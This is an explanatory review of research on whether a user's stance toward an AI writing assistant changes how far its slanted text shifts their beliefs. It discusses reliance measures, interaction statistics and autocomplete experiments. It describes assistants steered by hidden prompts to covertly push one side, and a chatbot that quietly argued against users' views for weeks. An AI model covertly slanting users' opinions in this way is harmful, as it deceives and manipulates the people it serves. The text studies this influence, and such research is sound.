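# Does a user's stance toward an AI assistant change how much it shifts their beliefs?

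## What user stance and belief shift mean, and how a study can test the link

AI assistants are programs that write text on request or continue what a person has begun to type. The text may favor one side of a disputed question, because somebody configured the assistant that way or because its training data favored that side, and working with such text can change people's opinions. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study how much opinions change, and whether they change less among people who edit, doubt or check the text than among people who accept it without doing so.

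Two hypothetical residents, Maya and Tomas, each write a short piece on whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Both use the same opinionated assistant, meaning one configured to favour one side, in this case the charge. Maya accepts nearly everything it offers. Tomas treats its text as a draft from a colleague he half trusts, so he cuts some sentences, rewrites others and adds an objection. A week later, both answer a survey about the charge. Has Tomas's opinion moved less than it would have if he had worked as Maya did?

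Most people would guess that it has, but they could easily be wrong. Tomas had to read every sentence closely to edit it, probably more closely than Maya did, and that may have given the argument more chance to persuade him.

### What goes into a stance

A user's stance is the way they approach the assistant. It has four parts: the role they take (author, editor or judge), the trust or suspicion they feel, the checking they do, and whether they formed a view before reading the assistant's. These parts can easily vary separately, though everyday advice to "be critical" treats them as one. An editor may polish every sentence of a text while accepting all its claims, and a suspicious user may check nothing because checking takes effort. Experimenters can also control some of the parts much better than others.

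Role is fairly easy to randomise. The experimenter randomly assigns half the participants to write with the assistant's suggestions and the other half to correct a finished draft. Forming a view first is even easier to randomise, because the experimenter only has to withhold the assistant's answer from some participants until they have typed their own. Strictly, this randomises only who types an answer, since many people already have a view on a subject like road charges.

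There is good reason to think a prior view matters. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) summarise many experiments on advice in which people typically moved only 20 to 30 per cent of the way from their own estimate towards someone else's. They also cite Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, who found that people weighed others' opinions largely even-handedly when they had no chance to form their own.

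Experimenters can't randomly assign trust itself, so they randomise something that produces it, such as a description of the source. *Beware of vested interests*, a study of how people reason about scientific claims, describes an experiment by Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez in which participants judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. Some conclusions came from a highly regarded member of the community and others from a corrupt local politician. Participants caught more of the faulty conclusions when they came from the politician, and judged the sound ones about equally well whoever the speaker was. These logic puzzles were very different from a conversation with a chatbot, but suspicion of an AI assistant would ideally have the same effect.

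Checking is the hardest part to isolate because the user decides whether to do it, though an experimenter can make it more likely. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in personnel selection, reports earlier findings that people who encountered system errors in training verified more afterwards. But such training probably also lowers trust, so a smaller belief shift among trained users could come from either more checking or lower trust.

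### Acting on advice and believing it

Belief shift is the change that using the assistant causes in a person's attitude or factual judgement. Reliance is acting on the assistant's output, for example by accepting a suggestion or switching to its answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat reliance as behaviour, distinct from any feeling or attitude. They note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload.

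A person can rely on a text without believing it. Suppose Maya, with ten minutes left before her deadline, hands in the assistant's piece unchanged but still thinks the charge is a bad idea. She has relied on the assistant fully, and her belief hasn't shifted. Belief can also shift without reliance. Tomas might delete every sentence the assistant offers and find, a week later, that he minds the charge somewhat less than before.

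The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier describes a starker case of compliance without belief in Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*. Of about 4,400 American soldiers captured in the Korean War, 23 chose to go to China when it ended, and the press took this as proof that brainwashing worked. Mercier thinks there were probably no real converts. The men had collaborated in the camps to win favours and expected courts martial at home, so it was safer to profess a doctrine they barely understood.

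For the same reason, a researcher can't infer Maya's opinion from her essay, especially when the assistant wrote most of it. The researcher has to ask for her opinion separately, after the task, and compare it with the opinions of people randomly assigned a different assistant.

Much of the older research concerns reliance, particularly automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the usual definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a recommendation that is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes the medical version, in which a doctor overlooks a harmful prescription because no alert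 appeared, or avoids a suitable medicine because of a mistaken alert. Maya could make both errors in one essay by leaving out night-shift workers because the assistant did not mention them and repeating a traffic figure that it invented. Checking does not reliably prevent these errors, and the prescribing paper cites studies in which some people made commission errors even though they had looked at the relevant information.

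### Measuring how far advice moves people

Most measures of reliance come from a set-up in which a "judge" gives an answer, sees the answer of an "adviser" and then gives a final answer. Where the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose Tomas guesses that 40 per cent of the city's households own a car. The assistant estimates 80 per cent, and Tomas revises his guess to 60. His weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 would mean he ignored the advice, and 1 would mean he adopted it.

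The ratio is undefined when the adviser and the judge give the same estimate, and a small revision can make it very large when their estimates are close. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore excludes cases where the estimates were less than five units apart and limits every ratio to the range from 0 to 1. The resulting weights were 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert, both above the 20 to 30 per cent that Trouche and colleagues give as typical.

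Weight of advice can come close to measuring belief. If Tomas honestly answers 60, he believes something close to that, at least for now. But he may be answering 60 just to please the experimenter, and be back at 40 the next morning.

For questions with a fixed set of answers, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju use simpler fractions in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). Suppose Maya answers twenty yes-or-no questions, sees the assistant's answers and may then revise her own. They agree on twelve at first. Of the other eight, she switches to the assistant's answer on four and keeps her own on four. Her agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that match the assistant's, is 16/20, or 0.8. Her switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements on which she switched, is 4/8, or 0.5. The agreement fraction is higher because it includes the twelve answers they already agreed on. Guo and colleagues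 exclude such answers in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) by defining reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the human one.

Switching to the assistant's answer can be the right choice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, describes appropriate reliance as telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju split it into two ratios. Suppose the assistant was right in five of Maya's eight disagreements with it, and she switched in three of those five. Her "relative positive AI reliance" is 3/5, or 0.6. In the other three disagreements she was right, and she kept her answer in two, so her "relative positive self-reliance" is 2/3. A user who always switches scores 1 and 0 on these measures, and a user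 who never switches scores 0 and 1. Neither shows discernment, the ability to resist bad influence while still accepting good influence. If a study measured only the fraction of disagreements in which users switched, a warning that made users who always switch stop switching entirely would seem very successful, even though they would be no better at telling good advice from bad.

These measures don't work well for conversation and co-writing. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that users often don't accept advice at a single moment, that influence builds up over many exchanges, and that a user may adopt one part of an answer while rejecting another. Opinions also usually have no correct answer to score against. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, among other things, measuring how far the final text differs from the user's own draft, which is useful but still measures reliance. To study Maya's opinion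 of the road charge, the researcher still needs a survey and random assignment.

### When a change of mind is unwanted

People consult assistants partly to change their minds, so not every belief shift is a harm. The worry is about unwanted shifts, and "unwanted" has three senses here that call for different evidence.

A person may not notice that their belief has changed. Tomas moves from 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale but is sure the assistant had no effect on him. A researcher can detect this by asking participants how much the assistant influenced them and comparing their answers with the measured shift. A person may also not endorse the change on reflection, as when Tomas learns that the assistant was slanted and wishes he had stayed at 3. To find this out, the researcher has to debrief participants and question them again. Or the evidence may not support the change, as when the invented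 traffic figure changed Tomas's mind.

Any of these can occur without the others. Maya may know exactly which argument persuaded her and be glad of it, yet be wrong because the argument relied on a false figure. Tomas may drift, without noticing, towards the view that the best evidence supports. So a stance could protect against one kind of unwanted change and not another. For instance, knowing that the assistant has an agenda might help people notice its influence without helping them spot a false number.

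### What a test of moderation looks like

A factor moderates an effect when the size of the effect depends on it. Here stance moderates the assistant's effect if the belief shift differs between stances. The simplest design has four groups: authors and editors, each with either a slanted or a balanced assistant. The balanced assistant is there because an editor needs something to edit; without any AI text there would be no editor's role to assign. With assistant coded 1 for slanted and 0 for balanced, and stance coded 1 for editors and 0 for authors, the model is

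shift = b1 × assistant + b2 × stance + b3 × (assistant × stance)

leaving out a constant and random error. The left-hand side is each person's measured change of attitude. The coefficient b1 is what the slant does to authors. Editing may itself move people a little whichever way the text leans, and b2 picks that up. The effect of the slant on editors is b1 + b3, so b3 is the amount by which editing changes the assistant's effect. It is the coefficient that answers the question about Maya and Tomas. A study that reports only b1 has shown that the assistant moves authors. One that reports only b2 has shown that editors and authors differ when the assistant is balanced.

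Suppose each group has 250 people, attitude changes have a standard deviation of 1, and the slanted assistant moves authors by 0.40 and editors by 0.20. Editing would then halve the effect, a difference worth knowing about. Each effect compares two groups, so its standard error is √(1/250 + 1/250), about 0.09. The difference between the effects involves all four groups, so its standard error is √(4/250), about 0.13.

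| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on authors | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Effect on editors | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.38 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.05 to 0.45 |

A study with a thousand participants, a respectable number for this kind of work, can detect both effects but not the difference between them. It therefore leaves open whether editing does nothing or removes the effect entirely. If the true difference is 0.20, a study of this size has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding it significant. Raising that chance to the customary 80 per cent would take about 780 people per group, or over 3,100 in all.

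The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the general point in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). His simulation, with a thousand cases and a standard deviation of 10, gives standard errors of 0.89 and 1.26, the same as in the example apart from the scale. The figure of 16 is based on the assumption that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. A study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average effect then has only a 10 per cent chance of detecting the interaction, and statistically significant estimates of the interaction are, on average, more than three times its true size. Readers objected that interactions need not be that small. Gelman agrees that this is an assumption, and his 2023 follow-up with the same title works through the alternatives. If editing eliminated the effect, the interaction would be twice the average effect and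 no harder to detect. Experiments of ordinary size can therefore detect a stance that eliminates the effect, but will often miss one that halves it.

An effect that is significant in one group but not in another doesn't show that the two effects differ. If the editors' effect had been 0.17, it would have fallen just short of significance, and a hasty researcher might have concluded that the assistant persuaded authors but not editors. Yet the difference between the two effects, 0.23 with a standard error of 0.13, would still have been compatible with zero. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this mistaken inference among the reasons why so many published tests of interactions appear to have succeeded.

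### Why accepters and refusers are the wrong comparison

Software logs record who accepted the assistant's suggestions and who refused them. Because people accept what they already agree with, the two groups' later opinions could differ even if the suggestions changed no one's mind.

Support for a policy can differ widely between people who accept an assistant's suggestions and people who refuse them, even when the assistant has changed nobody's mind. Suppose 500 supporters and 500 opponents of the road charge use an assistant that argues for it but persuades none of them. Eighty per cent of the supporters accept its suggestions because the text expresses their own view, and 20 per cent of the opponents accept out of haste. The accepters are then 400 supporters and 100 opponents, and the refusers are 100 supporters and 400 opponents. Support for the charge is 80 per cent among those who accepted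 and 20 per cent among those who refused.

Asking for opinions beforehand removes the crudest form of this error. But among people who start at the same point on the scale, those who accept the assistant's text may be less sure of themselves, more tired, or already half persuaded by the opening sentence. In the last case, the change in belief led to the acceptance, not the reverse. Randomly assigning the assistant does not help if the researcher then sorts participants by what they accepted, because participants chose for themselves whether to accept the slanted text.

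A study can instead randomise something that comes before acceptance, such as the role, and compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including the editors who never edited. This makes the estimate less precise. If only half the editors edit, the difference between the groups shrinks to about half the effect of editing on those who do it, and the example above shows that there was already little precision to lose.

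### Two accounts of how people take in a claim

Whether stance should matter depends partly on what happens when a person understands a sentence. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues hold that understanding a claim begins with accepting it, and that rejecting it is a later step that takes effort. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) recounts their best-known experiment, in which participants read statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Sometimes a distraction accompanied the signal, and participants then tended to remember the false statements as true. This is what one would expect if people believe a statement first and the distraction keeps them from rejecting it.

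Sperber and colleagues disagree. They argue that people have mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, that guard against misinformation from others and start working as soon as communication begins. They compare this to walking down a busy street, where people trust one another not to collide and can do so safely because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else. On this view, a listener trusts a speaker tentatively in order to understand them, and believes what they say only if these mechanisms detect no reason for doubt. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* describes one of the basic mechanisms, plausibility checking, in which people compare a message with what they already believe and are more likely to reject it the worse it fits.

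Hasson, Simmons and Todorov objected to Gilbert's Hopi experiment because nobody has any use for knowing that a Monishna is not a star. They ran a similar experiment with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and no longer found automatic acceptance. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated Gilbert's procedure with claims about the real world. Participants mistook false claims for true ones more often than the reverse when the claims were plausible, but more often mistook true claims for false ones when the claims were implausible.

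In reply, *Belief*, a philosophical defence of Gilbert's account, cites an experiment in which participants read a fictional police report containing details that the experimenters had labelled false. When participants were under mental load, false incriminating details led them to recommend longer prison sentences. They were evidently reasoning from the false details, not just misremembering how they were labelled.

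The two accounts lead to different predictions about Maya and Tomas. If Gilbert is right, protection depends on spare attention. Maya, who is writing under time pressure while suggestions keep arriving, should absorb more than Tomas, whose whole task is scrutiny, and a warning should help only readers with the time and the will to act on it. Mercier expects distraction to have nearly the opposite effect. He argues in Reason that people become more stubborn when their more sophisticated thinking is disrupted, because resistance is the older habit. On the vigilance account, Maya should reject a claim that clashes with what she knows even when she is busy, and a credible warning about the source should work, since people monitor sources anyway. The danger would come from plausible, well-argued text on subjects where the reader has no settled view, as is the case for many people with road pricing.

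Trouche and colleagues have relevant evidence from experiments in which the advice was just a number attributed to another participant. In one experiment, people discounted advice just as much under time pressure, which fits Mercier's view better than Gilbert's. They also asked 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then revise each estimate after seeing someone else's. For one country they swapped the numbers, presenting an arbitrary number as the participant's earlier answer and the participant's real answer as the advice. Seventy-six people did not notice. Their main finding, across four experiments of this type, was that participants who missed the swap favoured whichever number they thought was their own.

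If vigilance depends on telling one's own opinions from someone else's, it may work less well when an AI system finishes the user's sentences. An inline suggestion is text that appears at the cursor as a possible continuation, and the user can accept it by pressing a key. Once it is part of their paragraph, they may give it the weight people give their own opinions, which is one reason to examine autocomplete that argues one side.

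## Experiments with autocomplete that argues one side

Autocomplete that favours one side will affect the text people write with it, since they accept some of its suggestions. Earlier experiments with film and restaurant reviews had found evidence of this. Whether it also changes the writers' own opinions is less obvious, and two studies by overlapping teams have tested this. The first is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023).

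### Social media, for and against

The researchers recruited 1,506 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant wrote at least five sentences in reply to the question "Is Social Media Good for Society?" on a page that imitated the discussion site Reddit. A control group of 507 wrote without an assistant. Another 508 wrote with an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 with one that criticised it.

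The assistant worked much like the predictive text in Gmail or Outlook. When a writer stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, the software sent the draft to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. About a second and a half after the pause, a suggestion began to appear in grey, letter by letter, and grew to at least two sentences. Each press of the tab key accepted one word.

The researchers used two hidden prompts to keep the model's suggestions on one side. The first, placed before the participant's text, instructed the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. But when a participant argued firmly for the opposite view, the model's suggestions supported that view too. So the researchers added a second prompt just before the participant's latest sentence, asking for one more sentence on the chosen side. Human raters judged that 86 per cent of the complete sentences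 the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62 per cent when the model finished a sentence the participant had begun.

Another 500 people then labelled the sentences in the finished posts. In the control group, 28 per cent of sentences argued that social media is good and 38 per cent that it is bad. Writers with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that it is good (95% interval 1.83 to 2.30), and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad (1.79 to 2.24). These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are presumably odds ratios. If so, the favourable assistant raised the share of sentences arguing that social media is good from 28 per cent to about 44 per cent, which is a large increase but less than double.

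The assistants changed writers' opinions less than they changed the opinions expressed in the posts. In a survey after the writing task, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, against 35 per cent of the control group. On a numerical scale, the favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant moved them by 0.19 the other way. The opinions expressed in the posts moved by about 0.5, so inferring the writers' beliefs from their posts would have made the change look more than twice as large as it was.

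The study had no balanced assistant, so comparing assisted writers with unaided ones can't by itself separate the effect of the slant from the effect of having an assistant. But the two assistants moved opinions in opposite directions, which help with writing alone would be unlikely to do.

On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, wrote 25 per cent jointly with the model, and took 11.5 per cent entirely from suggestions. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions, while for one in ten the model wrote more than three-quarters of the post. Participants who probably already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its text.

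Jakesch and colleagues also checked whether the slant in the posts came from people in a hurry. They scored each sentence from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). The assistant moved the average score by 0.38 among participants who finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27) among those who took four to six minutes, which is still clearly above zero. This difference doesn't establish that taking more care halves the assistant's influence, because participants chose their own pace, and the slow writers may have cared more about the subject or known more about it. The scores also describe the posts, not the survey answers.

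Most participants did not notice that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10 per cent noticed when the suggestions matched their own view. Among those whose view the suggestions opposed, 30 per cent noticed, more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only about 20 per cent thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

The researchers did not ask participants for their opinions in advance, because they feared that people who stated a view would feel committed to it. They therefore had to estimate who agreed with the assistant. At the end, they asked participants what they had thought before the discussion, but the assistant had affected these recollections too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. This may partly explain why so few people noticed any influence, because a person who remembers their old opinion as closer to the new one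 has less of a change to notice.

### Standardised tests, fracking and the death penalty

The team repeated the experiment on a second topic and again found that the assistants swayed people, as Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. In March 2026, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published a larger study in Science Advances, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. It reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, both preregistered, meaning that the researchers had put their plans on record beforehand.

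In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others had an autocomplete assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that favoured testing. Its suggestions were about 24 words long, and participants could accept them by pressing tab. A third group had no assistant but read the model's arguments as a plain list before writing. A survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated subjects, to make the purpose harder to guess.

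On a scale from 1 to 5, users of the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. This is equivalent to almost half of them moving one step, such as from "not sure" to leaning in favour of tests. The assistant also had more influence than the list. If people changed their minds only because they saw arguments they had not considered, the list should have done about as well.

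The suggestions differed from the list in several ways, any of which could explain their stronger effect. Participants saw the list once, before they started writing, whereas the suggestions appeared repeatedly as they wrote, each continuing their own sentence. So could the amount of text each group read. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute the stronger effect partly to the assistant leading people to put biased viewpoints into their own writing, which is plausible, but this comparison can't isolate that cause.

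The second experiment fixed the main weakness of the 2023 study by measuring each person's change in opinion directly. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Users' opinions moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not move.

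Everyone in this experiment had stated a view before using the assistant, and their views still shifted. This doesn't show that forming a view first is useless, because the experiment had no comparison group that hadn't been asked beforehand. Participants had also only ticked a box weeks earlier, which is a weaker commitment than writing out an argument five minutes before using the assistant. Mor Naaman, a senior author of both studies, told Science News that he now turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, but neither study tested that habit.

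### The warning and the debrief

Since so few people had noticed the slant, the researchers expected pointing it out to reduce the shift. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and others afterwards. Neither group's views shifted any less. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

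Naaman and Williams-Ceci both describe the warning as one about bias, but Science News likens it to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The difference matters because a notice about mistakes would be poor protection against a slanted assistant. A one-sided argument can rely on true statements, such as that the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

The experiment is fairly good evidence against a strong protective effect from warnings, but poor evidence against a weak one. Participants fell into at least four groups: no assistant, assistant alone, assistant with a warning and assistant with a debrief. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 275 people, and the difference between warned and unwarned users had a standard error of about 0.09 standard deviations, or somewhat less if the analysis adjusted for participants' earlier opinions. If the assistant moves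 unwarned users by 0.4 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would detect a warning that halved the effect about two times in three, or more often with that adjustment. It would usually miss a warning that removed a quarter of the effect. Williams-Ceci put the result more cautiously in Dolan's report, saying that telling people about the bias "didn't reliably reduce" the influence.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that warnings roughly halved the persuasive effect of a chatbot. Warnings may have less effect with autocomplete because a chatbot that argues with someone is visibly trying to change their mind, while autocomplete appears only to be finishing a sentence. About three-quarters of the people who used the biased assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a writer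 who finds a suggestion reasonable has no obvious reason to resist it, even after a warning. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a 2026 study of AI that flatters its users, raises the further possibility that people believe a general warning but assume it applies to somebody else.

The warning's failure fits Gilbert's account better than the vigilance account, because people writing an essay have little attention to spare for a warning. But vigilance theorists could reply that writers don't treat a suggestion that completes their own sentence as somebody else's claim.

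The debrief is also the closest these studies come to testing whether people endorse the change on reflection. Participants who learned that the assistant had been slanted did not return to their earlier opinions. Perhaps they had considered the arguments and still found them convincing. But most users denied that the assistant had influenced them at all, so they would have seen no change to correct.

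### The people who accepted nothing

In the first experiment of 2026, roughly 30 per cent of the participants with the assistant accepted none of its words. News reports emphasized the finding that these participants' views also shifted. This would be a striking result for the question of stance, because someone who rejects every suggestion is about as resistant as a user can be without switching the assistant off.

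Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". That could describe an average over everyone who had the assistant, whether or not they used it. Such an average is the right estimate of the assistant's overall effect, but it can't show whether people who accepted no suggestions changed their attitudes. If the average shift was 0.45 of a point, those who accepted suggestions could have shifted by 0.64 and the others not at all.

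Dolan's wording, that the shift occurred "even among" the 30 per cent, suggests a separate comparison of these people with the control group. That would bear on the question directly, but they selected themselves, which could distort the result in either direction. Suppose the control group averages 3.0 on the five-point scale. The people who reject suggestions that favour testing may mostly be opponents, who would have averaged 2.6 without the assistant. If it moves them to 3.0, the comparison will show no shift despite the real change of 0.4. Or they may mostly be confident supporters with arguments of their own, who average 3.4 whatever the assistant does. The comparison will then show a shift of 0.4 that the assistant did not cause.

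The first possibility seems more likely, because people in the 2023 study accepted less of the suggested text when they disagreed with the assistant. Any shift found despite this would, if anything, be an underestimate. The second experiment's early opinion survey allows a better comparison, because people who accepted nothing can be matched with control participants who had given the same answer weeks before. Even then, the two groups may differ in how much they care about the issue or how they write. The 2023 software showed a suggestion only after the writer paused, so a fluent typist could have accepted nothing because few suggestions appeared.

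A smaller shift among people who refused every suggestion would not have proved that refusing protects anyone, because those people may have been harder to persuade in the first place. Psychologists face a similar problem when they ask people to write essays against their own opinions. Some participants don't comply, and researchers have traditionally dropped them from the analysis. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) points out that the people with the strongest attitudes are the most likely to defy the instructions and the least likely to change their minds. Dropping them makes writing the essay look more persuasive than it is.

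Experimenters could easily run a cleaner test by showing everyone the same kind of suggestions and disabling the tab key for a random half of participants. Any shift in that half's beliefs would have to come from something other than accepting the assistant's text.

People can also take up an assistant's ideas without accepting any of its words. Maya may ignore the grey text about cleaner air and then type her own sentence about it. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) controlled for the text people accepted and still found that suggested topics reached the final essays. Some of the 30 per cent may therefore have written the assistant's argument in their own words.

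### Why writing might change the writer's mind

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how writing affects the writer's opinions, usually by assigning people a side to defend. Four of their explanations could apply to autocomplete, and they imply different effects on a person who reads a suggestion and rejects it.

| Explanation | What changes the opinion | Someone who reads and rejects | The same arguments as a list |
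|---|---|---|---|
| New information | An argument the person had not considered | Shifts if the argument convinces them, whatever they type | Should work about as well |
| Dissonance | Discomfort at having written what one does not believe | Does not shift | Little effect |
| Self-perception | Inferring one's opinion from what one has written | Does not shift, or moves away from the assistant | Little effect |
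| Biased scanning | One side's arguments come to mind more easily | Shifts, unless rejecting brings objections to mind | A weaker effect |

New information is the simplest explanation, but Jakesch and colleagues doubt that it is the full one. They reason that if the assistant had convinced people argument by argument, its effect would have grown over the course of each post, but the posts favored its side from the first sentence. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a slanted suggestion can appear before the writer has finished that sentence, and the writer can accept it without a change of mind. The static list in the later study is better evidence that new information alone does not explain the effect.

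The dissonance explanation goes back to Leon Festinger. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* summarises his premise that people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts conflict, and that this motivates them to remove the conflict. A writer who opposes testing but has just handed in an essay praising it can remove the conflict by deciding that tests aren't so bad. Traditionally, the theory also requires that the writer felt free to refuse, because someone acting under orders has an excuse for what they wrote.

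Vaidis, Sleegers and their colleagues tested whether the freedom to refuse matters, using 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. Most of the students spent up to five minutes writing in favour of a rise in their own tuition fees. Experimenters reminded some of them that they could decline and simply told others to begin. A third group wrote about a neutral subject. The students who argued for higher fees ended up with different attitudes from those who wrote the neutral essay, but being free to refuse made no significant difference. Writing an argument evidently can change the writer's opinion, though perhaps not for the reason Festinger gave. Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science that the effect of the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis" of dissonance theory. But it supports the rival explanations equally well, because the neutral essay gave students no reason to think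 about the case for higher fees.

Self-perception theory doesn't assume any discomfort. It holds that people with no settled view work out what they think partly by observing what they do, so a person who has written three sentences in favour of testing concludes that they must favour it. The theory also predicts that someone who repeatedly rejects the assistant's arguments for testing should conclude that they are against it and move away from the assistant's position. A solid finding that these refusers moved towards that position would count against the theory, at least for those who kept the assistant's ideas out of their essays.

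Biased scanning is the idea that people writing for one side search for that side's arguments, which then come to mind more readily. The best support for it here comes from *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969), in which students expected to write but never did. Greenwald told 50 students that they would write in favour of either a general or a specialised college education, had them judge whether ten arguments on the subject were valid, and then asked for their opinions. Their opinions already leaned towards the assigned side. On a scale from 0 to 20, where higher scores favour specialised education, students who had first preferred a general education averaged 10.2 if they expected to argue for the specialised kind and 6.9 if they expected to defend their own view. Among students who had first preferred specialised education, the gap was about one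 point.

Greenwald thought that expecting to write had changed how the students read. Those who expected to defend their own view accepted arguments for it and dismissed those against. Those who expected to argue the opposite accepted about as many arguments from each side. He objected to the name "biased scanning" because the supposedly biased group was more even-handed. Similarly, a person who checks whether they can use each autocomplete suggestion may judge it more fairly than they would judge the same sentence in a list. This would explain why the list had less influence and how someone could change their view without accepting any suggested text.

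But Greenwald's students were assigned to argue the other side, while autocomplete users could argue whatever they liked. A firm opponent of testing who writes against it resembles the students who defended their own view, and those students were the hardest on opposing arguments. If this comparison holds, autocomplete should mainly affect people who start writing before they have decided what they think. Greenwald also suspected that the open-mindedness might not extend to familiar issues, where people have already learned their objections. However, the 2026 study reports shifts on the death penalty, a very familiar issue.

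Of the four explanations, biased scanning fits the reported results best, because it allows for the list having a weaker effect and for people shifting even when they accepted none of the suggestions. But if those people wrote the assistant's ideas in their own words, dissonance and self-perception could explain their shift equally well. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between the mechanisms.

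### Would it happen outside the experiment?

Two findings are evidence against the possibility that participants changed their answers to please the researchers. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they thought the study was about, only about 14 per cent mentioned an effect of the assistant on opinions. In the later study, participants whom the researchers warned about the tool's bias shifted as much as the others. Warned participants who wanted to please the researchers would probably have tried to show that they had resisted the tool.

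A wish to appear consistent is harder to rule out. Someone who has just submitted an essay in favour of testing might hesitate to oppose it a few minutes later, whatever they think. A survey on the same day can't distinguish this from a change of belief, and neither autocomplete study followed people for weeks afterwards.

The 2023 team also deliberately made the slant stronger than most users will encounter. Without the second hidden instruction, the model's suggestions sided with any participant who argued firmly against its assigned position. Ordinary autocomplete has no such instruction, so it will often continue the argument of writers who have already made their position clear. A mild slant would be most likely to have an effect at the start of a text, before the writer has committed to a position.

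Evidence on lasting effects comes from chatbots. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited several thousand people to use it for months. In one part of the study, they paid participants to discuss social media with it. The chatbot described social media favourably to a random half of them and weighed pros and cons with the rest. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, close to the 0.22 for the favourable autocomplete, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If autocomplete behaves similarly, more than half of its effect would last at least three weeks.

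The main part of the same study gives reason to doubt that repeated use adds to the effect. For eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against each treated user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from about zero to 0.069. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36. During the eight weeks, the chatbot seldom had an opening, and 40 per cent of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But Velez and colleagues found that users whose earlier conversations suggested they would give it more openings, and who did hear the argument more often, were no more persuaded.

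Autocomplete would also have few opportunities to persuade in ordinary use, because it can suggest arguments about fracking only to people who are writing about fracking. But when they are, it may have an advantage over a passing remark in a chat, since its suggestions appear while the user is working out what to say on the subject.

The chatbot study also includes a rough test of whether trust changes the effect. Participants who had trusted the platform beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.38), but even a large experiment could hardly have detected a difference between effects this small.

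Both autocomplete studies come from largely the same researchers, who have found the shift on at least six topics and with three generations of OpenAI's models. No independent team appears to have published an attempt to replicate it.

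## What writers do when they edit or reject suggestions

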